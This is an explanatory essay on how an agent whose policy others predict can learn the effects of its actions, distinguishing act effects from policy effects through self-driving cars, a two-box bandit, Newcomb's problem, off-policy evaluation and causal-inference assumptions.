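# Can an agent that others predict learn the causal effects of its own actions?

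## Two effects of an action when others predict it

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a program that steers a car. Agents mostly learn what their actions cause by trying them. The most reliable way to do this is to choose actions at random, as in medical trials and website experiments, because a random choice is unrelated to anything else that might affect the result. This method assumes that the rest of the world does not respond to how the agent chooses. But drivers, customers and rivals often form expectations about the agent and act on them, sometimes before the agent has done anything. An action then has one effect when the agent takes it once and everyone's expectations stay the same, and another when the agent adopts it as a rule that others come to expect. The two effects can differ in size or go in opposite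 directions.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that should arrive quickly and avoid collisions. Suppose the car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. Careful days bring fewer accidents, presumably enough to outweigh the slower trips, so the experiment favours careful driving. The company then puts many of these cars on the road, all of them always careful. Other drivers read about the cars or meet a few, learn that they rarely take risks, and start to cut them off and deny them the right of way. Trips now take much longer than on the careful days of the experiment, and some of the safety gain disappears.

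The experiment correctly measured the effect of a day of careful driving when drivers do not specifically expect it, but the company needed to know the effect when drivers expect careful driving every day.

### Do drivers respond to what they expect?

A woman in Austin told InsideEVs that she goes ahead of Waymo's robotaxis even when she doesn't have the right of way: "I know that automatic car is gonna stop" (*Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*). *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) found that people also bullied a self-driving car in this way in an online experiment with a simplified driving task. Repeat bullying fell significantly when the car used an adaptive policy that punished bullying.

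Measurements from real traffic partly fit this account. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 scenes recorded by Waymo's cars for moments when a human driver changed lanes into the space ahead of another vehicle. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. Most of the difference remained after the cases were matched by speed (7.51 against 9.25 metres). However, cut-ins under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymos. The authors suggest that drivers may exploit the car's caution on purpose, or may have adjusted their sense of risk to a car that brakes reliably. Either would be a response to the car's expected behaviour. But the authors also note that the difference may instead arise because a Waymo keeps a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, which leaves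 room for cut-ins that would not otherwise happen. Drivers would then be reacting to the space in front of them rather than to what they expect the car to do.

A simulator study separates the two better. *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) had 30 people decide whether to overtake while a car approached in the opposite lane. The approaching car always ran the same programmed manoeuvres, but in half the trials the participants believed that the experimenter was driving it. Across 3,438 decisions, this belief made no detectable difference. The paper also describes a pattern in earlier studies of other manoeuvres. Drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of automated cars in two studies that had told them beforehand how such cars behave, while studies without that briefing found no difference. Comparisons across separate experiments are weak evidence, but we would expect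 this pattern if the label "automated" has little effect by itself and drivers respond to what they believe about how the car drives.

Waymo has meanwhile changed how its cars drive. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), one of its product directors said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", which it needed to do to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. Other drivers will learn about a change like that, and Waymo could not have found out what would happen then by having a single car drive assertively on a few random days.

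### Acts and policies

A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. The rule can be fixed, such as "always drive carefully", or random, such as "toss a coin each morning". A *reward* is a number that measures how well things went for the agent. *Exploration* means taking actions that do not currently look best to learn what they lead to. A *predictor* is any party whose behaviour depends on what it expects the agent to do, such as a driver waiting at a junction.

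Causal inference, the study of how to get from data to causes, distinguishes seeing an action from doing it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the difference with physicians who give treatment A to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment B to everybody else. With one choice of the example's numbers, nobody on A recovers, against 37.5% of those on B. Yet A is the better treatment, since 40% of patients would recover if all received A and 30% if all received B. The recorded rates are misleading because age influences both the prescription and the recovery. The notation do(a) stands for an *intervention*, in which someone sets the action to a from outside, so that its usual causes (here the patient's age) no longer determine it. Random assignment is such an intervention, which is why the car's daily draw looked like a sound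 experiment.

For the car, though, "do(careful)" is ambiguous because it specifies how the car drives today but not what the other drivers expect. This ambiguity arises even in the simplest case, and including the policy in the notation removes it. It is a further problem whether a choice that others have already foreseen counts as an intervention at all.

Write π(a) for the probability that policy π gives to action a, and R(a,π) for the expected reward of taking a while others respond to π. The expected reward of the policy as a whole is the average over its actions:

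V(π) = Σ π(a) R(a,π)

The *act effect* of choosing a over b is R(a,π) − R(b,π). Others respond to the same policy π in both terms, and only the action differs. The *policy effect* of adopting π instead of π′ is V(π) − V(π′), which includes the change in how others respond. An act effect is always relative to a policy. For example, driving carefully for a day may be worth much more among drivers who expect the agent to be aggressive than among drivers who expect it to yield.

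Most theory of learning by trial and error doesn't need to distinguish the two effects. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that reinforcement learning, the field that designs programs to learn from rewards, ordinarily assumes that the environment does not depend on the agent's policy. In the notation above, R(a,π) is then just R(a). Always doing a has value R(a) and always doing b has value R(b), so the policy effect between these two rules equals the act effect. An agent that has measured the reward for every action therefore also knows the value of every policy.

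Bell and colleagues drop the assumption and define a Newcomblike decision process, in which both the rewards and the chances of moving from one situation to another may depend directly on π. Unlike a game, their model does not require other parties to respond rationally. This suits traffic, since few people reason well about rare disasters such as crashes. It also suits recommendation systems, whose users sometimes avoid a video they would enjoy because they know what the system will show them afterwards.

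### The two-box bandit

They also give the smallest example in which the two effects differ. It is a *bandit*, a repeated choice among actions with uncertain rewards in which every round starts afresh. In each round, the agent faces an open box that contains 5 and a closed box that contains either 10 or nothing. It can take only the closed box (*one-boxing*) or take both (*two-boxing*). The agent's policy one-boxes with probability p. Before the agent acts, a predictor who knows p puts 10 in the closed box with probability p.

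One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average. Two-boxing pays the same amount plus the 5 in the open box, so 5 + 10p. The value of the policy is

V = p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing, p | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Advantage of two-boxing | Value of the policy, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

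Whatever the agent's policy, even if it is to always one-box, two-boxing in a single round earns 5 more than one-boxing. This is the act effect. But always one-boxing earns 10 a round and always two-boxing earns 5, so the policy effect favours one-boxing by 5.

An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin in every round will, over a long run, average about 5 from one-boxing and about 10 from two-boxing. These averages correctly measure each action's reward when the predictor expects a coin toss. But they are the reverse of what the agent would earn by always taking the same action, which is about 10 for one-boxing and about 5 for two-boxing. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner that keeps exploring and scores each action by its past rewards can settle only on always two-boxing.

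Switching from always two-boxing to always one-boxing changes the agent's payoff in two steps. At first the closed box is still empty, so leaving the open box behind costs the agent 5. This is the act effect. The predictor then learns of the new policy and starts to fill the closed box, which adds 10, so the agent ends up 5 ahead. Small changes split in the same proportion. Raising p by one percentage point costs the agent 0.05 a round from the open box and adds 0.10 a round because the closed box holds more on average. An agent that compares its two actions only under one policy learns the act effect but misses the gain from the predictor's response.

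In the car example, two-boxing corresponds to careful driving. Bell and colleagues compare it to a manoeuvre that lets other drivers cut in without risk. The bandit is a more extreme case than any road, since its predictor responds fully and immediately. Bell and colleagues expect most real problems to be only partly of this kind, because most of what surrounds a car reacts to what the car does and not to its policy.

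### What the predictor responds to

The bandit's predictor knows the agent's policy. Other predictors foresee the particular action or extrapolate from the agent's past actions. The kind of predictor an agent faces determines what it has to vary to learn each effect.

**A predictor that knows the policy** knows the odds of the coin but not how it will land. Bell and colleagues think this is realistic for software, because a program can draw random numbers that no outsider foresees, while anyone with its source code can work out the odds or estimate them by running the program many times. An agent facing such a predictor learns the act effect by varying its actions under a fixed policy, as the coin-tosser does. To learn the policy effect, it must vary the policy and let the predictor know each time. In the bandit, it could one-box a fifth of the time for one long stretch, earning 6 a round,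 and four fifths of the time for another, earning 9. The comparison would show that one-boxing more often increases its earnings.

**A predictor that foresees the action** can predict it even when a coin toss decides it. Suppose the predictor fills the closed box when it expects one-boxing, and is right nine times out of ten for either action. One-boxing then averages 9. Two-boxing averages 6, since it pays 5 in nine rounds out of ten and 15 in the tenth. These averages do not depend on how often the agent chooses each action, so the agent would earn the same amounts by always one-boxing or always two-boxing. The agent can therefore learn the policy effect just by varying its actions, and Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary model without a policy can represent this version.

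The act effect is now the hard one to learn, because the contents of the closed box change along with the action. The agent's average reward from one-boxing no longer equals what it would get by one-boxing with the predictor's expectations unchanged, because the predictor expected one-boxing in most of those rounds. To learn the act effect, the agent needs a source of randomness that the predictor cannot foresee, or someone who overrides its choice after the predictor has filled the box. The predictor's mistakes can also help if the agent finds out afterwards what the closed box contained. Among the rounds with a full box, the reward was 15 for two-boxing and 10 for one-boxing. That comparison is safe in the bandit because the payoffs never change, but in real life the occasions on which someone misjudges an agent may be unusual in other ways too.

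**A predictor that extrapolates** bases its predictions on the agent's past actions. Today's action cannot affect today's box, but the predictor will use it when filling later ones. Suppose the predictor fills the closed box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxing in the last hundred rounds. The agent can easily learn the act effect by holding those hundred rounds fixed, varying today's action at random, and looking only at today's reward. Two-boxing earns 5 more, as before.

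The policy effect takes many rounds to appear in full. If an agent that has always two-boxed switches to one-boxing, its expected reward is 0 in the first round, 0.1 in the second and 0.2 in the third. The expected reward returns to its earlier level of 5 in round 51 and reaches 10 in round 101. By the end of round 101, the expected total since the switch equals what two-boxing would have earned. An agent that tries the new policy for only fifty rounds will earn less on average in each of them than it did before, and is likely to give the policy up.

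Some human drivers have read about the cars and so have some idea of the policy, while others go by the cars they have met. Both groups form expectations about a type of car rather than about each individual car. If one car in a large fleet drives assertively for a month, hardly anyone's expectations change, so the company measures something close to an act effect, even though that car followed a single policy throughout. To learn the policy effect, the company would have to change many cars at once, in a place where people meet them often enough to notice.

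### Newcomb's problem

The bandit is derived from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Nozick restated it in Gardner's 1974 magazine column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices presents two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the being has predicted that you will take only the second box, and nothing if it has predicted that you will take both. You choose after the being has filled the second box or left it empty.

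Nozick set out an argument for each choice. The first is that if you take only the second box, the being has almost certainly foreseen it and you will almost certainly get the million, whereas taking both will almost certainly leave you with $1,000. The second is that the money is already in the second box or it is not, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both. The first argument works even if the being is not very accurate, because with these sums one-boxing has the higher expected payoff at any accuracy above 50.05%.

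Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how well one can expect things to go given that one takes them, so it recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause. It recommends two-boxing because the choice cannot change what is already in the box. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* reports that philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years and are not close to consensus.

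Two conditions of Nozick's original story matter for learning. First, if the being expects a person to decide by some random event, it leaves the second box empty, which penalizes the method an agent would normally use to investigate the effects of its actions. Second, the person chooses only once. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) states explicitly that only the money from a single episode counts and that nobody may choose in order to influence later predictions. Without that condition, a person could take one box simply to build a reputation, which causal decision theory would endorse. But an agent that learns by trying needs many rounds, and over many rounds it has this motive whenever the predictor looks at its past choices.

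Neal also asks how such a predictor could work. He argues that a moderately accurate one could examine people, look into their histories and use statistical patterns in who takes one box and who takes both. In that case, he thinks two-boxing is right. Near-perfect accuracy, he argues, would require simulating the person's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, the person deciding cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation, whose choice determines what goes into the box. Neal concludes that even causal decision theory then recommends one-boxing. The effects of a choice therefore depend on how the prediction is made, and the predictor's accuracy alone is not enough to determine them.

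People who face the choice for real money seldom know any of this. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran versions of the problem with 1,305 participants, mostly with a sure $1 in one box and either $3 or nothing in the other. In their first study, 41% took only the uncertain box when they heard that an AI system had predicted their choice, against 26% when they heard that a random wheel had filled the box. No system had actually predicted anything, so neither a single choice nor a settled habit could influence the contents, and one-boxing cost a dollar. In a later study, some participants played five rounds in which the uncertain box was always empty, and they saw the result each time. One-boxing declined, but 30.6% of them still took only the uncertain box in the fifth round.

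## What random exploration and reweighted past data can identify

In the example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the patients' age distorted the physicians' records, a problem that statisticians call *confounding*. The physicians could have avoided it by tossing a coin to choose each patient's treatment. The result of a coin toss doesn't depend on age or anything else about the patient, including causes that nobody has thought to record. With enough patients, the two treatment groups have about the same mix of ages, and the difference between their recovery rates is the effect of the treatment.

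A more exact version of this argument uses *potential outcomes*. Y(A) is the result a patient would have on treatment A, and Y(B) is the result the same patient would have on B. We observe only one of the two for each patient. But if a coin flip decides who gets which treatment, the patients on A are a random sample of all patients, so their average result estimates the average of Y(A) for everybody, and likewise for B.

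The argument rests on a few assumptions. Every action must have a positive probability (*positivity*), because an action that nobody takes leaves no data. The assignment must be independent of the potential outcomes. Each patient must also have a single Y(A) that stays the same however the experimenter assigns treatments, a condition we can call *stability*. *Regression and Causality* (2020) quotes the statistician Donald Rubin's version, that the outcome is the same "no matter what mechanism is used to assign treatment". When an experiment runs over time, researchers usually also assume that outcomes don't depend on future treatments (*no anticipation*).

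### Which assumptions a predictor breaks

In the two-box bandit, an agent that chooses by coin toss satisfies the first two assumptions when the predictor knows only its policy. Both actions have positive probability, and the closed box is equally likely to be full whichever way the coin lands, because the predictor knows the odds but not the outcome. The stability assumption fails because the average payoff from one-boxing is 10p, where p is the probability of one-boxing, and therefore changes with the policy.

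An experiment can violate stability without its data revealing the violation. In *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025) give the example of a two-person household in which each person votes only if the other is treated. If the experimenter always treats exactly one person, the treated person never votes and the untreated one always does, so the treatment seems to lower turnout by 100 percentage points. If the experimenter treats either both or neither, it seems to raise turnout by 100 points. If a separate coin toss decides each person's treatment, it seems to have no effect. Each result is correct for its own assignment rule. Aronow and colleagues point out that data from one rule cannot show whether the result would hold under a rule that produces other combinations of treatments, because those combinations never occur in the data.

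A predictor that foresees the action itself violates the independence assumption instead, because full boxes then tend to coincide with one-boxing, much as old age coincides with treatment A. If we count the box's contents as an early outcome of the round, it also violates the no-anticipation assumption.

If the predictor extrapolates from past actions, today's reward depends on what the agent did in earlier rounds. Experimenters call this a *carryover effect*. *Unifying regression-based and design-based causal inference in time-series experiments* (Lin and Ding, 2025) measures it by regressing each outcome on the current treatment and a number of earlier ones. Suppose again that the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxing in the last hundred rounds. A coin-tossing agent that used this method would find that one-boxing lowers today's reward by 5 and adds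 0.1 to the reward in each of the next hundred rounds. The sum is +5, which equals the policy effect of always one-boxing instead of always two-boxing. So an agent can learn a policy effect from random actions if the predictor uses only past actions, the regression includes enough earlier rounds, and the effects of separate actions add up. Lin and Ding note that without additivity, the effect they estimate generally depends on the probabilities with which the experimenter assigned the treatments.

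### Reweighting old data

Trying out a new policy can be expensive or dangerous, so people often estimate its value from data gathered under an old one. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. Firms use it, for example, to compare candidate recommendation systems before any user sees them (*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, 2026).

Call the old policy the *behaviour policy*, β, and the new one the *target policy*, π. The agent has followed β for n rounds and recorded an action Aᵢ and a reward rᵢ in each. Compared with what π would do, some actions are too rare in this record and others too common. *Importance weighting* corrects for that by multiplying each reward by the ratio of the action's probabilities under the two policies:

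V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(Aᵢ) / β(Aᵢ)] rᵢ

In a long record, action a appears in a share β(a) of the rounds. Its average reward is R(a,β), because others were responding to β the whole time. The estimate therefore converges to

Σ β(a) · [π(a) / β(a)] · R(a,β) = Σ π(a) R(a,β)

The weights cancel β(a), the frequency of the action, but they leave the β inside R(a,β). The true value of the target policy is V(π) = Σ π(a) R(a,π), which differs from the estimate by

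V(π) − Σ π(a) R(a,β) = Σ π(a) [R(a,π) − R(a,β)]

This error is zero if nobody responds to the policy. Work in this area usually assumes that nobody does, for instance in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026).

Suppose an agent in a two-box problem has one-boxed 90% of the time, and the predictor knows this. In 1,000 rounds, the agent one-boxes about 900 times, for an average payoff of 9, and two-boxes about 100 times, for an average payoff of 14. To evaluate always two-boxing, the agent gives its one-boxing rounds a weight of 0 and its two-boxing rounds a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The estimate is 10 × 100 × 14 / 1,000 = 14. The same calculation gives 9 for always one-boxing.

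| Target policy: probability of one-boxing | Estimate from the old data | True value | True value minus estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.9 (the old policy) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 7.5 | −4 |
| 0 | 14 | 5 | −9 |

An agent that trusted these estimates would switch to always two-boxing, expecting its earnings to rise from 9.5 to 14 a round, but they would fall to 5.

Staying close to the old policy makes the error smaller but does not make the estimate any better for choosing between the two policies. If the target policy one-boxes with probability p, the error is 10(p − 0.9) and the true gain from switching is 5(p − 0.9). The error is always twice the gain, so the estimated gain has the wrong sign for every change in policy, however small.

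More data does not reduce the error either, because the error formula does not contain n. The 95% confidence interval for the value of always two-boxing runs from about 11.3 to 16.7 with 1,000 rounds and from about 13.9 to 14.1 with a million. It narrows around 14 as chance variation averages out. The predictor expected 90% one-boxing in every round, so no round shows how often it fills the box for an agent that never one-boxes.

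The same data do give the right act effect. The difference between the two estimates is 14 − 9 = 5, and an agent with this policy earns 5 more by two-boxing in a single round than it would have earned by one-boxing. Both averages come from rounds in which the predictor responded to the same policy, so its response cancels out of the comparison. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists two conditions for interpreting such estimates causally: the recorded outcome must be the one that belongs to the action taken, and the choice of action must be independent of the potential outcomes given the recorded history. The bandit's data meet both conditions if "potential outcome" means the reward that an action would bring while the predictor expects β. An act effect under β requires stability only among the rounds that β produces.

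In traffic, the act effect probably changes with the policy, so a correct estimate for one day of careful driving could become wrong once careful driving is common.

### No anticipation

Researchers who experiment on a single unit over time have had to state what that unit may know. Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, studied a hedge fund that randomly assigned trading orders to human traders or computer algorithms. They assumed that each outcome could depend on current and earlier treatments but not on later ones. A predictor that foresees the agent's actions breaks this assumption. *When do common time series estimands have nonparametric causal meaning?* (2019) separates it from a similarly named assumption, that treatments do not depend on future outcomes, which an agent could break by foreseeing how the world will respond.

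The usual defence of the first assumption is that nobody knows the treatment schedule in advance. In a *switchback experiment*, a company switches a whole market back and forth between two treatments at random times. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) argues that the design itself prevents anticipation, since a ride-hailing passenger does not know the price in the next hour. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) makes the same point about drivers.

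Even if the schedule is hidden, passengers can still notice that about half of all hours are cheap. If they do, some will put off a trip when the price is high. The experiment then measures the effect of a cheap hour among people who are used to changing prices. If the company made every hour cheap, nobody would have a reason to wait for a lower price, and demand in a cheap hour could be quite different.

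Tests of the assumption have the same limitation. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) checks whether current outcomes are associated with the next treatment. The test redraws the later treatments many times with their original probabilities to see how large an association chance alone would produce. It can therefore detect people who foresee particular treatments, but not people who respond to the probabilities, which never change. Applied to the contents of the closed box, the test would detect a predictor that foresees the action but not one that knows only the policy.

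Economists have discussed this problem for decades. The survey *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) accepts that random assignment can guarantee no anticipation for units that passively receive a treatment. But people who plan under uncertainty may change their behaviour when the distribution of future treatments changes. For example, current spending depends on beliefs about future taxes. These people's potential outcomes then depend on the experimental design as well as on the treatments. The survey therefore defines potential outcomes separately for each design, which makes the no-anticipation assumption harmless because the definition already includes people's beliefs about the odds. But the experiment then measures only the effect of a surprise deviation from a given rule, which corresponds to the act effect. It does not measure the effect of a permanent change in the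 rule, which corresponds to the policy effect and which economists typically need a model of behaviour to work out.

Researchers who assume no anticipation are worried that people will learn of a planned treatment and act on it before it starts. In *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) argue that the usual formula for the assumption does not express this worry. Read literally, it rules out effects of a future treatment on the past, which no ordinary causal model allows anyway. They therefore represent the plan and the treatment as separate variables, and restate the assumption to say that the plan has no average effect on outcomes before the treatment starts. Their main example is the expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. States usually announce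 an expansion in advance, and the paper cites evidence that insurers in Pennsylvania changed their premiums before the federal government had approved the state's expansion.

This matters for *difference-in-differences*, a method that subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the treated group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state announces an expansion, and insurers' reactions raise coverage from 80% to 82% before it starts. Afterwards coverage is 88%. In a similar state without such a plan, coverage goes from 80% to 81% over the same period. The method gives (88 − 82) − (81 − 80) = 5 percentage points. But without the plan, coverage in the first state would presumably have been 81%, so planning and carrying out the expansion added 7 points. The 5 points are the effect of carrying out the expansion once it had been announced, provided that coverage would have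 reached 83% if something had blocked the expansion after the announcement. Piccininni and colleagues suggest, at least in principle, an experiment that blocks the treatment after it has been planned, to separate its effect from that of the plan. This resembles overriding the agent's choice after the predictor has filled the box.

### Evaluating a policy to which people will adapt

The agent can get the right values from the two-box data, but only with information that the data do not contain. Suppose it finds out after each round what was in the closed box. Under β, the box is empty and the agent two-boxes in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of rounds. Under a policy of always two-boxing, this would happen in every round. If the agent weights that 1% of rounds by 100 and all others by 0, the estimate is 5, which is correct. The old data show what two-boxing earns when the box is empty, but to choose the weights,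 the agent also has to know how often the predictor would leave the box empty under the new policy. It cannot learn that from data collected under one policy.

Recent work fills this gap with a model of how people respond. In *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) consider a bank that wants to evaluate a new lending policy with data from an old one. Applicants pay off debts or move money to qualify, so a different policy would produce a different set of applications. Two people who started in different positions may also submit identical applications, and the bank could not tell which of them would act differently under the new policy.

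In their solution, the bank keeps its policy private until people apply. It records each applicant's original details, and sends those it rejects a few suggested changes with the chance of approval that each would bring. The bank can then infer from people's choices how much they mind the effort. Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of approval with no change, 50% after a small change and 60% after one that takes twice the effort. If the applicant picks the small change, the 30 points it adds must be worth the effort to them, and the extra 10 points must not be worth the further effort. From many such choices, the bank estimates how aversion to effort varies across the population and predicts what people would do under the new policy. It then weights each past case by the probability of the whole sequence (first decision, changed application, final decision) under the new policy, divided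 by its probability under the old one.

Vo and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate converges to the true value under their assumptions. These include that applicants choose only among the suggested changes or change nothing, and that the bank knows how much effort each change takes relative to the others. They tested the method on invented data and on German credit records with simulated responses added. The estimates converged as predicted, but they were wrong when the researchers gave the method the wrong parameters for applicants' effort. We don't yet know how well it works on real people, who may not behave as the model assumes. The method also requires the bank to control what applicants learn and when, and a car company doesn't have that control over other drivers.

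Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, derives the error of a standard evaluation for the case in which people can change whether they qualify for a treatment but not how much they would benefit from it. One of Bong's examples is a subsidized programme for building credit, where applicants can improve their records by becoming an authorized user of somebody else's credit card. The true value of an eligibility rule differs from the standard estimate by

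E[τ(X) · 1{X does not qualify, but can qualify at an acceptable cost}]

X stands for a person's original characteristics and τ(X) for the average benefit of treatment to people with those characteristics. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 for people who meet the condition in braces and 0 for everyone else. The error is the total benefit or harm to people who qualify for treatment by adapting, divided by the size of the population. If they benefit on balance, the standard estimate understates the rule's value.

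An institution can allow for adaptation if it knows how far people can adapt. In Bong's simplest model, everyone can raise their apparent benefit by up to the same amount. If that amount is 0.35, an announced cutoff of 0.35 admits exactly the people whose true benefit is at least zero. No single cutoff does this if one group can raise its apparent benefit by 0.90 and another by only 0.35. A cutoff of 0.90 keeps out everyone the treatment would harm, but it also excludes people in the second group with positive true benefits below 0.55.

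In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) use the performance of past policies to help forecast that of a new one, without modelling individual choices. They allow the agent's actions to change the system over time, but assume that the way it changes stays fixed. This could suit a predictor that always extrapolates from past actions by the same rule. But drivers who read that a company has replaced its software may suddenly change their expectations in a way that the old data don't indicate.

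### Varying whole policies

An agent that has no trustworthy model of others' responses has to try different policies and let others respond to each. *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (2020) concludes that learning whom to treat calls for new kinds of experiment when people behave strategically. Vaccine trials are a useful precedent, because a vaccine also protects people who do not receive it, to an extent that depends on how many others do. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes trials that randomize twice, first among whole communities and then among the individuals in them. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports that a health programme in Honduras used this design, randomly assigning each village a share of households to treat and then choosing the households at random.

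A car company could do the same with cities. It would randomly assign each city a probability of careful driving, such as 20%, 50% or 100%. Each morning, every car in the city would be randomly set to drive carefully with that probability, and aggressively otherwise. Within a city where both styles occur, comparing careful days with aggressive days would give the act effect under that city's policy. Comparing the overall results of cities with different probabilities would give the policy effect.

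The assumptions behind a randomized trial then apply to policies instead of acts. The company must assign policies to cities at random, and what happens in one city must not depend on the policy in another. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* makes a similar assumption for vaccines, that people in different groups have no contact. Keeping cities independent is hard with cars, because drivers read national news. Each city also counts as only one observation of its policy, however many trips the cars make there. Drivers need time to learn what to expect, and they may behave differently if they know they are in an experiment.

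Positivity is also hard to satisfy, because there are infinitely many policies between always careful and always aggressive. The company can test only a few and has to guess how the others would do. In the original bandit, an agent that knows V rises linearly with p needs to test only two policies. But suppose the predictor fills the box only for agents that one-box at least 95% of the time. An agent that tried one-boxing 20% and 80% of the time would earn 4 and 1 a round, and would probably conclude that it should one-box less, although always one-boxing would earn it 10.

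## Whether a predicted choice counts as an intervention

Agents make most of their choices by thinking about what to do, without tossing a coin. If a predictor can foresee the result of that thinking, the agent's own record may be misleading. With the predictor that foresees the action and is right nine times out of ten, for example, the record favours one-boxing by 3 (9 against 6), while the act effect favours two-boxing by 5. An argument from the theory of causation explains the discrepancy:

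1. The effect of an action is what would follow if somebody intervened to bring the action about.
2. An intervention must be independent of the outcome's other causes.
3. When a predictor foresees a choice, the choice and the prediction have causes in common, such as the agent's habits, and the prediction is one of the outcome's other causes.
4. So a foreseen choice is not an intervention, and what follows it does not show the action's effect. A choice by coin toss is an intervention if nobody can foresee the coin.

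### What an intervention requires

The first premise comes from the old idea that if C really causes E, then manipulating C in the right way should be a way of changing E (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*). The manipulation has to be done in the right way because a person can change two things at once and credit the wrong one. The philosopher James Woodward's version of the theory therefore requires an intervention to replace the action's usual causes, to affect the outcome only through the action, if at all, and to be independent of anything that affects the outcome by another route.

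If the agent always acts on the result of a coin flip that the predictor cannot foresee, the flip meets these conditions. A decision that the predictor foresees fails the last condition, because it is correlated with whether the box is full.

If an agent decides to use a coin with particular odds and the predictor knows those odds, the choice of odds affects the payoff through both the agent's actions and the contents of the box. The choice is therefore a faulty intervention on the action. But an agent that wants to learn the policy effect should count both routes, so it needs an intervention on the policy, like the random assignment of policies to cities. The online essay *Decision theory* makes a similar distinction between setting an agent's action and setting the "innards" that produce the action. A predictor that has examined the innards would respond only to a change in the innards.

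### One formula, two recommendations

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), reinterpreted the dispute over Newcomb's problem in terms of interventions. In their causal graph, arrows run from the person's disposition to both the prediction and the choice, and from each of those to the payoff. An intervention adds an arrow to the choice from an outside cause.

The *causal Markov condition* is a rule for working out what a causal graph implies about probabilities. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern paraphrases it as the claim that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or we have already taken into account something that both of them cause. None of these exceptions applies to the intervention and the prediction, so if we learn that somebody intervened to make a person take one box, we learn nothing about what the predictor put in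 it.

An example in Huttegger (2023), *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, shows that the option with the higher expected payoff can depend on whether your choice counts as an intervention. Suppose the million is there with probability 90% if you take one box and 10% if you take both. Taking one box then has an expected payoff of $900,000, and taking both has an expected payoff of $101,000. If your choice is an intervention, the million has the same probability q whichever option you choose. Taking one box then has an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × q, and taking both has an expected payoff $1,000 higher. Both calculations use the same formula for expected payoff. Glymour and Meek conclude that much of the debate is misplaced, because it depends on whether we condition on an act or on an intervention that brings the act about.

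Schwarz reports in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* that Judea Pearl and Christopher Hitchcock have both endorsed the proposal that causal decision theory should work with interventions. But the proposal leaves open whether agents should regard themselves as intervening. Stern (2019) points out in *Decision and Intervention* that Glymour and Meek take no position on this.

### Can deliberation be an intervention?

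Whether a predicted choice counts as an intervention depends on why the predictor sometimes errs. Schwarz describes two possibilities. In one, the agent's disposition fully determines its choice, but the predictor has imperfect evidence about the disposition. Nothing outside the disposition can then change the choice, so the agent cannot intervene in the technical sense. But Schwarz argues that such an agent still faces a decision. For example, a robot that runs a fixed program faces decisions, and many people study decision theory in order to write such programs.

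In the other case, the agent's disposition does not fully determine which box it takes. Random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles might occasionally move its hand to the other box. These fluctuations satisfy the definition of an intervention, but the agent does not control them, and Schwarz thinks it would be wrong to judge a choice by what follows from a muscle twitch.

That objection matters less for an agent that wants to learn. Twitches would provide excellent data on the act effect if the agent could tell which rounds they had decided. Schwarz's first case is worse for the learner because no round contains an intervention, so the agent has to rely on the predictor's mistakes. Even that would fail if the predictor could not be wrong under any circumstances.

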